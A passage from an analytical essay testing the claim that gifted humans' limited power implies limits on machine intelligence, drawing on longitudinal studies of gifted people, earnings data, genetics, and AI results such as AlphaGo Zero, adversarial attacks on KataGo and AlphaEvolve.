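The two accounts do agree that extra time helps more than extra people. Yudkowsky thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he admits that this is an impression from a distance. In Henrich's formula, with $\alpha$ at seven times $\beta$, doubling a population of 5,000 raises the gain per generation by a third, while doubling the number of generations doubles the total gain. If machines had to learn from each other as imperfectly as people do, adding more of them would bring the same diminishing returns.

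## What long-term studies of exceptionally gifted people found

Some people do far more with what their culture gives them than others do, and Chollet's argument about gifted people depends on how much more. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he treats it as obvious that people with exceptionally high IQs don't show "proportionally exceptional levels of personal attainment". This can be checked, because psychologists have followed gifted children into adulthood since the 1920s, and economists have more recently matched test scores with earnings records and lists of publications.

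### What an IQ of 170 means

An IQ of 170, taken here as "exceptionally high", is 70 points above the average, or 4.67 standard deviations of 15 points each. If scores still followed a bell curve that far from the average, about one person in 650,000 would score higher, or roughly 520 people in the United States.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | One person in | Expected number in a sample of 2,200 |
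|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 | 0.07 |
| 170 | 4.67 | 650,000 | 0.003 |

The publisher of the Wechsler test, the most widely used IQ test for adults, set the fourth edition's scale using results from 2,200 people. A group that size almost certainly includes nobody above 170, so the publisher couldn't know how such people would do, and the scale stops at 160. To find ten people above 170, the publisher would have had to test about 6.5 million.

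Luck adds to the problem, because people with extreme scores have usually been lucky on the test as well as able. If scores on two sittings correlate at 0.9, people who score 170 the first time will average 163 the second time, and about one person in 75,000 scores above 163. Many of the famous scores near 200 come from an older method that divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old got 150. These scores don't correspond to ranks on the bell curve.

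The word "proportionally" is harder to defend. An IQ scale has no zero point that stands for no intelligence, and its units are a convention. Some British tests have used a standard deviation of 24 instead of 15, so a person who scores 170 on the usual scale would score 212 on those. Her score is 1.7 times the average on one test and 2.1 times on the other, and neither ratio measures how much more intelligent she is than the average person.

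Using rank instead of score doesn't help define a proportionate achievement. A man equally far up the ranking for height would be nearly 2.1 metres tall, which is less than a fifth taller than average. The 520 richest Americans, who hold the same rank for wealth, are all billionaires, with thousands of times as much as a typical household. Chollet doesn't specify whether a proportionate achievement should resemble the height or the fortune, and the scale doesn't determine which. Research can answer the narrower questions of whether people with higher scores achieve more on average and whether the gains stop at some level.

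### Terman's Californian children

The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began the first large study in 1921. He asked Californian teachers to nominate their brightest pupils, tested the nominees, and selected about 1,500 children with IQs of at least 135, and usually at least 140. Most were born around 1910, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives.

By 1950, when the men were about 40, about 800 of them had published 67 books and more than 1,400 scientific and professional articles, and held over 150 patents. Terman thought that most such totals were 10 to 30 times what he would expect from 800 randomly chosen men. According to *Systematic Literature Review*, a survey of research on the working lives of gifted adults, Terman's group and others like it also had higher incomes than comparison groups that included college graduates, though the gifted people's longer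 education might explain the difference.

The main flaw in Terman's study is how he chose the children. He relied partly on teachers to nominate them, and teachers tend to notice pupils from comfortable homes. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued in 1956 that children from the same kinds of family might have done about as well if Terman had picked them without a test. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for his subjects, which makes it harder to know what they would have achieved without him.

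Two comparisons within the group avoid some of this. Terman's team found that the most and least successful men differed only slightly in childhood IQ, but much more in family background and persistence. Only about half of the women had steady careers, though they had passed the same test as the men. American employers and universities shut women out of many jobs in the 1930s and 1940s, so the test could not have predicted what these women would publish or earn.

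None of the children Terman selected for his study won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team tested and rejected because their scores were too low later did. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize in physics for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for his work on subatomic particles.

The two rejections and the absence of laureates among the boys Terman selected are weaker evidence than they seem. If two sittings of a test correlate at 0.9, a child who would average 140 over many sittings scores below 135 about one time in seven, so a single sitting will miss some children who belong in the group. Terman selected about 850 boys. Suppose that one American man in 500,000 of that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, which is about the right order of magnitude, and that Terman's boys had a hundred times the usual chance. The expected number of winners among them is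 then 0.17, so the most likely result was zero even if high IQ was an enormous advantage. The two rejections do show that a person can reach the top of physics without scoring above Terman's cutoff on the day of the test.

### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

A test written for ordinary children is poor at separating the top 1 per cent from the top 0.01 per cent, because both groups get nearly everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, avoided this problem by giving the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children of 12 or 13. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the design as a 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four groups came from talent searches, and the fifth consists of graduate students in science and engineering.

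The two oldest groups contain about 1,650 people who were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. About forty years later, they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, secured 681 patents and won $358 million in research grants. That is an average of 4.6 articles each, though the minority who became professors must have written most of them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman was one of the participants. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a post on his blog, he was surprised to read that 15 per cent of his fellow participants were chief executives, and wondered whether the figure included self-employed people who ran small businesses. That is a fair question about any study that relies on people's own descriptions of their jobs.

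The group closest to Chollet's "exceptionally high-IQ humans" is 320 people who, before turning 13, scored at least 700 out of 800 on the mathematical half of the SAT or 630 on the verbal half. The researchers put this level at one child in 10,000, which would correspond to an IQ of about 156. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reports that ten years later, members of the group were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate, and several had already produced notable literary, scientific or technical work.

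*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) covers the same people at 38. By then 44 per cent had a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine, compared with 22 per cent of people in the top 1 per cent and 2 per cent of all Americans. Their rate was therefore 22 times the national one, down from more than 50 times in the earlier paper, mainly because the two papers count different things. Fifty times 2 per cent would be 100 per cent, so the earlier figure must count only a narrower, rarer kind of doctorate. Many of the 320 also held senior positions in business, medicine, law and universities.

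The comparison between 22 and 44 per cent matters for Chollet's premise because both groups are already far above average. If ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 130 or so, the second group should have done no better than the first. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The second group is a hundred times rarer and only twice as likely to have a doctorate, but doctorates are a poor measure here because they don't reflect achievement beyond the degree, and no group's rate can exceed 100 per cent.

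Schools or parents entered the children in both groups for a talent search, and the study has no randomly chosen group with equally high scores. Families that send a 12-year-old to sit a college entrance exam probably care about education in other ways too. Results from other samples partly ease this concern. A separate Duke University search found 259 children at the same level, and 37 per cent of them had doctorates by about age 40. The review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the pattern within the top 1 per cent also appears in random samples, and finds no threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering.

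### Whether the benefits level off

Even so, many people believe in a threshold, often at an IQ of about 120. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the idea on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain, the oldest begun in 1957. Unlike the talent searches, these studies recruited representative samples. For each outcome, such as income, education or health, Brown and colleagues checked whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line.

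The relationship between intelligence and outcomes hardly ever curved. Depending on the outcome, a straight line explained between almost none and about a quarter of the differences between people, and allowing for a curve explained only a tenth of a percentage point more on average. Clearer Thinking, which publishes decision-making tools, found much the same in its own data when it compared people with low, average and high scores, except on one measure of being a good employee.

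This is the best evidence that higher ability keeps helping above an IQ of 120, but it does not extend close to 170. Among 48,558 people, one would expect about 66 with an IQ above 145 and one or two above 160. With so few people, the statistics would not detect even a sharp change in the trend above 160.

The main evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 men's scores on a compulsory military service test with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The men took the test at 18 or 19 (Fortune, 2023). Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed flat, at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

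Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to luck and family background. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the theory behind this, which Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu worked out with simulations in 2012. Where early success breeds later success, or where chance plays a large part, the very top consists largely of moderately able people who were lucky, because they far outnumber the most able. Suppose a country has 100 brilliant workers and 3,000 fairly able ones, and that 20 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second reach the highest pay. The highest-paid group then contains 20 brilliant people and 90 fairly able ones, even though a brilliant worker was nearly seven times as likely to reach it.

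So the Swedish study measured how able the highest earners are, while Chollet's premise is about how much the ablest people achieve. Ability could level off among the highest earners even if achievement keeps rising steadily with ability. The data also reveal little about extreme scores. The Swedish army sorts its results into nine bands, each half a standard deviation wide except at the ends. The top band starts at the equivalent of an IQ of about 126, so men with IQs of 127 and 170 get the same score.

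The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the three researchers worked, noted that the results might not apply to other countries. Within weeks of the study's appearance, the Finnish economist Marko Terviö checked this in a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), using the Finnish army's tests and earnings at the same ages. His graph is remarkably similar to the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but steeper above it. The average man's test-score rank rises by 8 percentiles between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, and by 12 between the 90th and the top percentile.

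Terviö also looked at how earnings vary with test scores, which is the relationship that matters for Chollet. He found that average earnings rise across the whole range of scores, and slightly faster at the top. He cites work on Finnish inventors that shows a similar pattern. About 7 per cent of the men with the highest score on the visual puzzles later filed a patent, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

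He then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, who had studied falling scores among Norwegian conscripts, to compare more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. In Norway, as in Finland, the rise is steepest at the top. Some high-scoring men earn very little, but hardly any top earners have very low scores.

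The reason Sweden differs is unclear. Terviö could think of no economic mechanism that would work in one country and not in the other. He suggests that some of the highest Swedish earners may take their income as capital gains, which the study did not count, or that the young men who later earned most may not have tried hard on the test. Sweden tested men before their service started, while Finland tested them in the first weeks of it. His own data are also limited for top earners, because the Finnish statistics office replaces all wages in the top percentile with a single figure. But this should flatten the curve, so it can't have created the steep part.

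Both sides agree that in all three countries the top 1 per cent of earners are only about one standard deviation above ordinary earners in ability, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 115. That is about what we would expect if ability helps steadily but isn't the main influence on earnings. If income and ability correlate at 0.4, people with incomes far above average are, on average, 0.4 times as far above average in ability. On a bell curve the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so top earners would average 0.4 times 2.67, or 1.07, standard deviations above the mean in ability.

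### Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Earnings are a crude measure of achievement, since a great mathematician may earn less than a mediocre banker. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, measured achievement in mathematics instead. Since 1959, countries have sent teams of up to six teenagers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each contestant tries to solve six new problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule studied all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They traced who earned a doctorate, what each person published and how often it was cited up to 2015, and who was invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians or won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

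The design has a great advantage over studies of eminent people because it also includes the people who did not become mathematicians, who were the majority. About 22 per cent of the whole group earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1 per cent spoke at the congress, and 0.2 per cent, or about nine people, won a Fields Medal.

Scores predicted all of these outcomes. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country, and allowed for the year in which they competed. Each additional point went with:

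- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the congress
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal

The average score was 16 and the standard deviation was 11. If the relation holds over a gap of ten points, the higher scorer of two contestants would publish about 30 per cent more and receive about 50 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on the easy ones. All of these teenagers had already succeeded in national competitions, so differences in ability apparently still matter among people most of us would call brilliant.

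Agarwal and Gaule also compared the medallists who became mathematicians with the roughly 89,000 other people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1990 and 2010. The medallists published more, and their lead was much larger in the highest honours. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This figure is uncertain because it is based on fewer than ten winners among the contestants and 145 gold medallists with doctorates.

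The second half of the study supports Chollet. Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule report that the contestants from low-income countries also produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. These percentages are approximations based on logarithms, and an exact conversion gives about 29 and 43 per cent. Contestants from middle-income countries fell in between.

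Dividing one result by the other gives a rough measure of how surroundings compare with talent. Coming from a low-income country was associated with about the same drop in both publications and citations as scoring 13 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation. For doctorates, the equivalent is 16 points.

Agarwal and Gaule looked up the medallists' later jobs by hand. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to be found in other academic fields or in visible positions in industry, which is evidence against the idea that contestants from these countries put their talent to other uses. These contestants may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would mean less ability, though rich countries have better training camps. Agarwal and Gaule can't separate these explanations from poorer universities and the need to earn money quickly.

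High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but supplied 48 per cent of the contestants and 64 per cent of the gold medallists. A study of contestants leaves out children who never heard of the competition, so the full effect of surroundings is probably larger than the exchange rate suggests.

The study's main flaw, as a test of raw ability, is that olympiad scores reflect practice as well as talent, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate the two. A high score might also help a career directly, by raising a teenager's confidence or getting her into a better university. Unlike research problems, olympiad problems all have solutions, which contestants must find within hours and without books. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who thought that young people seriously interested in mathematics would "lose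 nothing by ignoring" the contest. He may well be right about any particular student, but scores do predict citations thirty years later, so the contest must measure more than a knack for tricks.

### Newton, Einstein and von Neumann

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, and Aaronson offers three to Chollet's premise: von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Newton derived the motions of the planets from a single law of gravitation, and Einstein explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for half a century. Both had human brains and worked with much the same books and instruments as their colleagues.

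We know about these men only because of what they achieved, so their lives don't show what usually happens to people with such brains. The bell curve implies that about 3,000 of the roughly two billion people alive in the 1920s would have ranked above an IQ of 170. Historians of science could perhaps name a few dozen candidates. The rest may have lacked schooling, interest or luck, or they may have had everything they needed and still done nothing remarkable. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras when he sent his theorems to mathematicians in England in 1912 and 1913. If G. H. Hardy had ignored his letter, as others did, hardly anyone would know Ramanujan's name.

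We don't know the three men's IQs. In 1926, the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated scores for 300 historical geniuses from accounts of their early lives. But biographers write about the childhoods of people who became famous, and they look for signs of brilliance, so these estimates can't be used as evidence that high IQ leads to fame.

*Improving Gifted Talent Development* cites a count that credits about 100 scientists with saving more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. To measure how much each scientist contributed, we would also need to know how long someone else would have taken to make the same discovery. Two people discovered natural selection at about the same time, so the delay without Darwin might have been short, while general relativity might have taken much longer without Einstein.

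The three men's lives are more useful as evidence about power. Newton ran the Royal Mint and lost a fortune in the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Von Neumann came closest to real influence, as an adviser on nuclear weapons and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, but the government didn't carry out the early attack on the Soviet Union that he favoured.

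### How much of the premise holds

Chollet is right that exceptionally gifted people don't take over the world, but this may be what we should expect. In the strongest relations that Brown and colleagues found, ability accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. An IQ of 170 is 4.67 standard deviations above average. If the same correlation holds for achievement in general, and the relation stays linear up to that IQ, which nobody has been able to test, people with an IQ of 170 would on average be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean in achievement. That is about the top 1 per cent, the level of a senior surgeon or a respected professor, and it is much like what Kell, Lubinski and Benbow found among their 320 people at age 38.

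By the same arithmetic, people whose achievements are one in 650,000 would have an average IQ of 135, so most presidents and billionaires would not come from the extreme end of the scale. Even if every additional point of ability helped, the world would therefore look much like the one Chollet describes, where many very clever people have good jobs but few are in charge.

His premise is therefore true of power but mostly false of achievement. The 1-in-10,000 group earned doctorates at twice the rate of the top 1 per cent, and the best olympiad contestants became the best mathematicians far more often than other talented people did. He is right to emphasise circumstances, since coming from a poor country could set a contestant back by as much as 13 points out of 42. If the premise means that extra ability stops bringing extra achievement somewhere within the range that tests can measure, its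 best support is the plateau in Sweden, but researchers who looked for the same plateau in Finland and Norway found a continued rise instead.

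## Whether the human range sets a limit for machines

Gifted people mostly do well and hardly ever take charge of the world. How far this counts against powerful machines depends on a comparison. How probable would the record be if much larger or faster minds were powerful, and how probable if they were not? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes the comparison exact:

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

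$R$ is the record of the cleverest people. $H$ is the hypothesis that a mind much larger or faster than a human one could do things no person or organisation can. If the last fraction is close to 1, the record barely changes the odds.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky thinks it is close to 1. He can easily imagine worlds where a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could get a great deal done, but von Neumann himself is no more impressive than he was in ours. But one version of $H$ predicts a different record, because if a little extra ability were enough for dominance, somebody would probably have dominated by now. The example below therefore splits $H$ in two, with percentages invented for illustration.

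| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of the record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little extra ability brings great power | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Only a much larger or faster mind is powerful | 40% | 95% | 43% |
| Even such a mind is not powerful | 50% | 99% | 56% |

The total probability of $H$ falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If the first two rows start at 40 and 10 per cent instead, it falls from 50 to 19 per cent. So the record is strong evidence against $H$ for people who thought a few dozen IQ points would bring great power, but weak evidence for others.

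It was reasonable to start with a low figure in the first row because, as the studies of gifted people showed, a steady link between ability and achievement, with a correlation of 0.5, already produces a world in which the cleverest people have good careers and few of them rule. Extending that straight line wouldn't help Chollet, because 20 standard deviations of extra ability would then bring 10 of extra achievement, more than anyone has ever had. His argument works only if the line flattens somewhere above the human range, and data from inside that range can't show whether it does.

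### How alike human brains are

The human range is small in physical terms. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites a sample of 46 men whose brains measured between 1,050 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the largest was less than one and a half times the size of the smallest. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3 and warns that childhood nutrition or parasites might affect both. He adds that a brain 25 per cent larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, because people with such brains exist.

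Extrapolating from these data to machines means going far beyond the brain sizes measured, and it gives numbers nobody should believe. The spread among the 46 men suggests a standard deviation of about 100 cubic centimetres, so each extra 100 would go with about 4.5 IQ points. If the relation were causal and linear, doubling the brain's size would add nearly 60 points, and a brain 100 times as large would add more than 5,000.

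Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments, and calls humanity "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space". But we can't infer from one dot what the rest of the space contains. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes human intelligence as a sample of one, and warns against confusing what any general intelligence would need with what humans happen to have. A sample of one is a poor basis for judging whether the limit is near or far away.

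### The genetic argument

Yudkowsky also has a biological reason for thinking that geniuses share everyone else's design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten gene variants, each useless without the other nine, and half the population carried each one. If people inherit the variants independently, the share who have all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

That would still be about eight million people today, so the number doesn't rule such people out. But natural selection would favour the variants only weakly, because someone with one of them benefits only by having the other nine as well, which happens one time in 512. Complex machinery evolves more easily when one part is useful by itself and spreads to nearly everyone. A second part that relies on the first can then spread too, and eventually everybody has the whole mechanism. Einstein could have had a better-tuned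 version of it, but not a large new mechanism of his own.

Comparing relatives can test whether differences in intelligence come from combinations of ten genetic variants. If they did, identical twins would be alike but other siblings would hardly resemble each other. A sibling of a child with all ten variants would have them all only about 4 per cent of the time, assuming that one copy of each is enough. The physicist Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) gives IQ correlations of 0.82 for identical twins raised together and 0.47 for full siblings raised together. Siblings share about half of the genetic differences and are a little more than half as alike as identical twins, which is what one would expect if many variants each add or subtract a small amount.

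Genetic surveys point the same way. van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, analysed about 490,000 people and found 620 common variants linked to test scores. Common variants of this kind typically shift a score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Rare variants that cut a gene's protein short do more, and in earlier work they lowered scores by between a quarter and one standard deviation. That resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a shared engine with "bits and pieces" sometimes missing. (The researchers had to estimate scores for the many participants who never took the test, so some of the 620 may have more to do with schooling or income.)

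Such surveys examine one variant at a time and would overlook a ten-part combination. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, a study of about 3 million people, tested for one departure from simple addition, where the second copy of a variant has a different effect from the first, and found no significant case. Interactions between different genes are harder to detect. Common variants explain only about 16 per cent of the differences in the 2026 study, while twin studies attribute 60 to 80 per cent to genes as a whole, so there may be genetic effects that the surveys have missed. The twin and sibling data are better evidence against large combinations.

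Hsu accepts that brains contain complex machinery, but thinks that people differ mainly in small adjustments to it. He goes further than Yudkowsky by estimating how much such adjustments could raise intelligence. If 10,000 variants of equal effect influence intelligence, one standard deviation corresponds to roughly the square root of 10,000, or 100 favourable variants. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more than most people. Someone with every favourable variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average. This figure is rough. In another of Hsu's examples, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900, so removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by 30 standard deviations.

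Even 30 standard deviations is five times von Neumann's distance from the average. Breeders have achieved changes of this size in other traits. After a century of selection, the oil content of two lines of maize differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. But Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants came from a signal weaker than the noise, and effects that add up among living people might stop doing so long before one person had all the favorable variants. Domestic hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for their wild ancestors, but nobody expects breeders to reach ten a day. Still, if the calculation is even partly right, the cleverest person so far is well below what the ordinary human design allows.

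### The cleverest chimpanzee

Yudkowsky also objects to the form of the argument. He points out that the same reasoning would take the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets as proof that no human can walk on the Moon. Humans have walked on the Moon, so the achievements of a species' best members can't be a reliable limit on what a different design can achieve.

The best reply is that people reached the Moon through culture. No astronaut could have built a rocket alone, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago was no closer to building one than a chimpanzee was. If the gain came from accumulating knowledge, a machine can't repeat it just by having a better brain. The tests on apes and small children fit this reply, since the children outperformed the apes mainly at learning from others.

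In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Apes can't control their voices well, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner later taught sign language to another chimpanzee, Washoe. She learned more than a hundred signs but never learned to read or do arithmetic. Both homes offered far more of human culture than a chimpanzee brain could use, so a better brain would have made a great difference there.

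Culture and brains therefore work together, and we can't divide the credit between them, just as we can't divide the credit for a field's area between its length and its width. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

A defender of Chollet could answer that humans can now understand anything that can be understood. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, and the simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra while the person still did not. Yudkowsky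 concedes that humans seem able to understand every future technology we can now imagine, but he considers this weak evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless.

The chimpanzee case refutes the general rule that the best members of one kind set a limit for the next kind. But we can't use it to estimate how large the next gap would be, because there has been only one such gap, and two things changed in it at once.

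### AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, experimenters could change the player and keep everything else the same. The rules are fixed, millions of people have played it over the centuries, and the level of the best human players is well known. Yudkowsky points out that nobody, not even von Neumann, could have worked out the game's strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players.

David Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, reported that their program AlphaGo Zero had done this. It began with the rules and random moves. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network had. The developers then trained the network to choose the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, which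 improved the next round of searching.

Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* explains that the original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from a large library of human games. It then played 30 million training games over several months, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the original 100 games to 0. After 40 days, it beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger successor to the original, by 89 games to 11, according to ZME Science.

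Measured in games, AlphaGo Zero learned slowly. It played about 19 games a second for three days, and a person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. By Chollet's 2019 measure, it might therefore not be very intelligent. Yet it surpassed everything people had learned about winning at Go, in less time than most beginners need to become mediocre players. An estimate of what a machine could do at Go, based on the best human players of the past thousand years, would have been far too low.

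### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

The victory was less complete than it looked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's responses, and its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

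The first attack got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. After the researchers blocked that attack, training produced another. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. This attack won 95.7 per cent of games against a version that considered 4,096 positions per move, which is already much stronger than any human, and 72 per cent against one that considered ten million.

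The attacking program loses to ordinary amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats world champions. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the ring attack still won 65 per cent of games against a KataGo network from December 2023. They won 56 per cent against a May 2024 network that had more defensive training, even when it considered 65,536 positions per move. Humans can easily play the positions involved correctly.

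This is good evidence for part of the situational claim. KataGo became superhuman in the kinds of position that arise in self-play, but its skill didn't fully extend to positions that self-play rarely produces. Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaGo Zero went past "all human knowledge of Go" now needs an exception for something most club players know. (AlphaGo Zero was never public, so outsiders couldn't test it, but Wang and colleagues cite another team that beat a copy of its successor, AlphaZero, in a similar way.) However, it took a machine and a great many practice games to find the trick, and the best human players still lose without it.

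### From Go to mathematics

Go is unusually well suited to machine learning. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules determine who won, and losing a game does no harm. DeepMind (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding and finding new materials. Yudkowsky went further and saw no strong reason why a future "AGI Zero" could not overtake human reasoning and science in the same way. But no simulator reproduces a clinical trial or an election exactly, so a program can't run millions of them and learn from the true results.

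Mathematics is between these cases. A machine can use a proof-checking program such as Lean to check whether a formal proof is correct, just as it can use the rules of Go to determine who has won. But the number of possible steps is unlimited, and no program can certify that a theorem was worth proving.

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was enough for a gold medal, which about one in ten contestants won. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Five contestants got full marks, so the best humans were still ahead.

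Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better solutions to open problems. Language models write programs, a computer scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind reports that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. People still chose the problems and decided how to score the answers.

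A machine can improve on the best human work outside games with a small board and a few rules, at least where a computer can check the answers quickly. We don't yet know whether the same methods will work as well in medicine or politics, where checking takes years and people disagree about what counts as success.

### How wide the human range is

Alexander's 2017 post began with a puzzle about how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability. The researcher Katja Grace had found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest, and that computers took decades in many other fields. This conflicted with Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If he were right, AI should take a long time to reach the level of an average person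 and then almost no time to pass Einstein.

Grace attributes differences in human intelligence to harmful mutations, which constantly appear and make some brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this is little evidence of how hard the machine would be to improve. Alexander thought this explained why people vary, but not why their range looks so wide compared with the gap between mice and humans.

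He considered two explanations based on how people and programs do the task. Human brains might be so badly suited to chess that most people use hardly any of their brain's capacity when they play, like a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Or machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average performance falls within the human range.

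Finally, he suggested that the human range really is enormous. The largest and smallest brains in the sample of 46 men differ by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest is only about 550 cubic centimetres larger than a big chimpanzee's. If the average person is very far above a mouse, Einstein could also be very far above the average person.

A reader called cnq7 offered a simpler account of chess in the comments. Early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move of depth multiplied the work, so exponentially faster computers brought only steady progress. Rough numbers fit this account well. A beginner has a chess rating of perhaps 800 and a world champion about 2,800. By a common estimate, doubling a program's speed added about 60 points, so covering the 2,000 points took about 33 doublings, or 50 years at one doubling every 18 months.

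On this account, the time a machine needs to cross the human range depends on the method as much as on the people. More recent cases vary widely:

| Task | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Level with the weakest players | Beat the world champion (1997) | About 50 years |
| Go programs | Beat an 11-year-old with a huge handicap (1997) | Beat Lee Sedol (2016) | 19 years |
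| AlphaGo Zero, one training run | Random moves | Beat the program that had beaten Lee Sedol | 3 days |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Worse than the weaker of two human testers (2012) | Better than the stronger one (2015) | 3 years |

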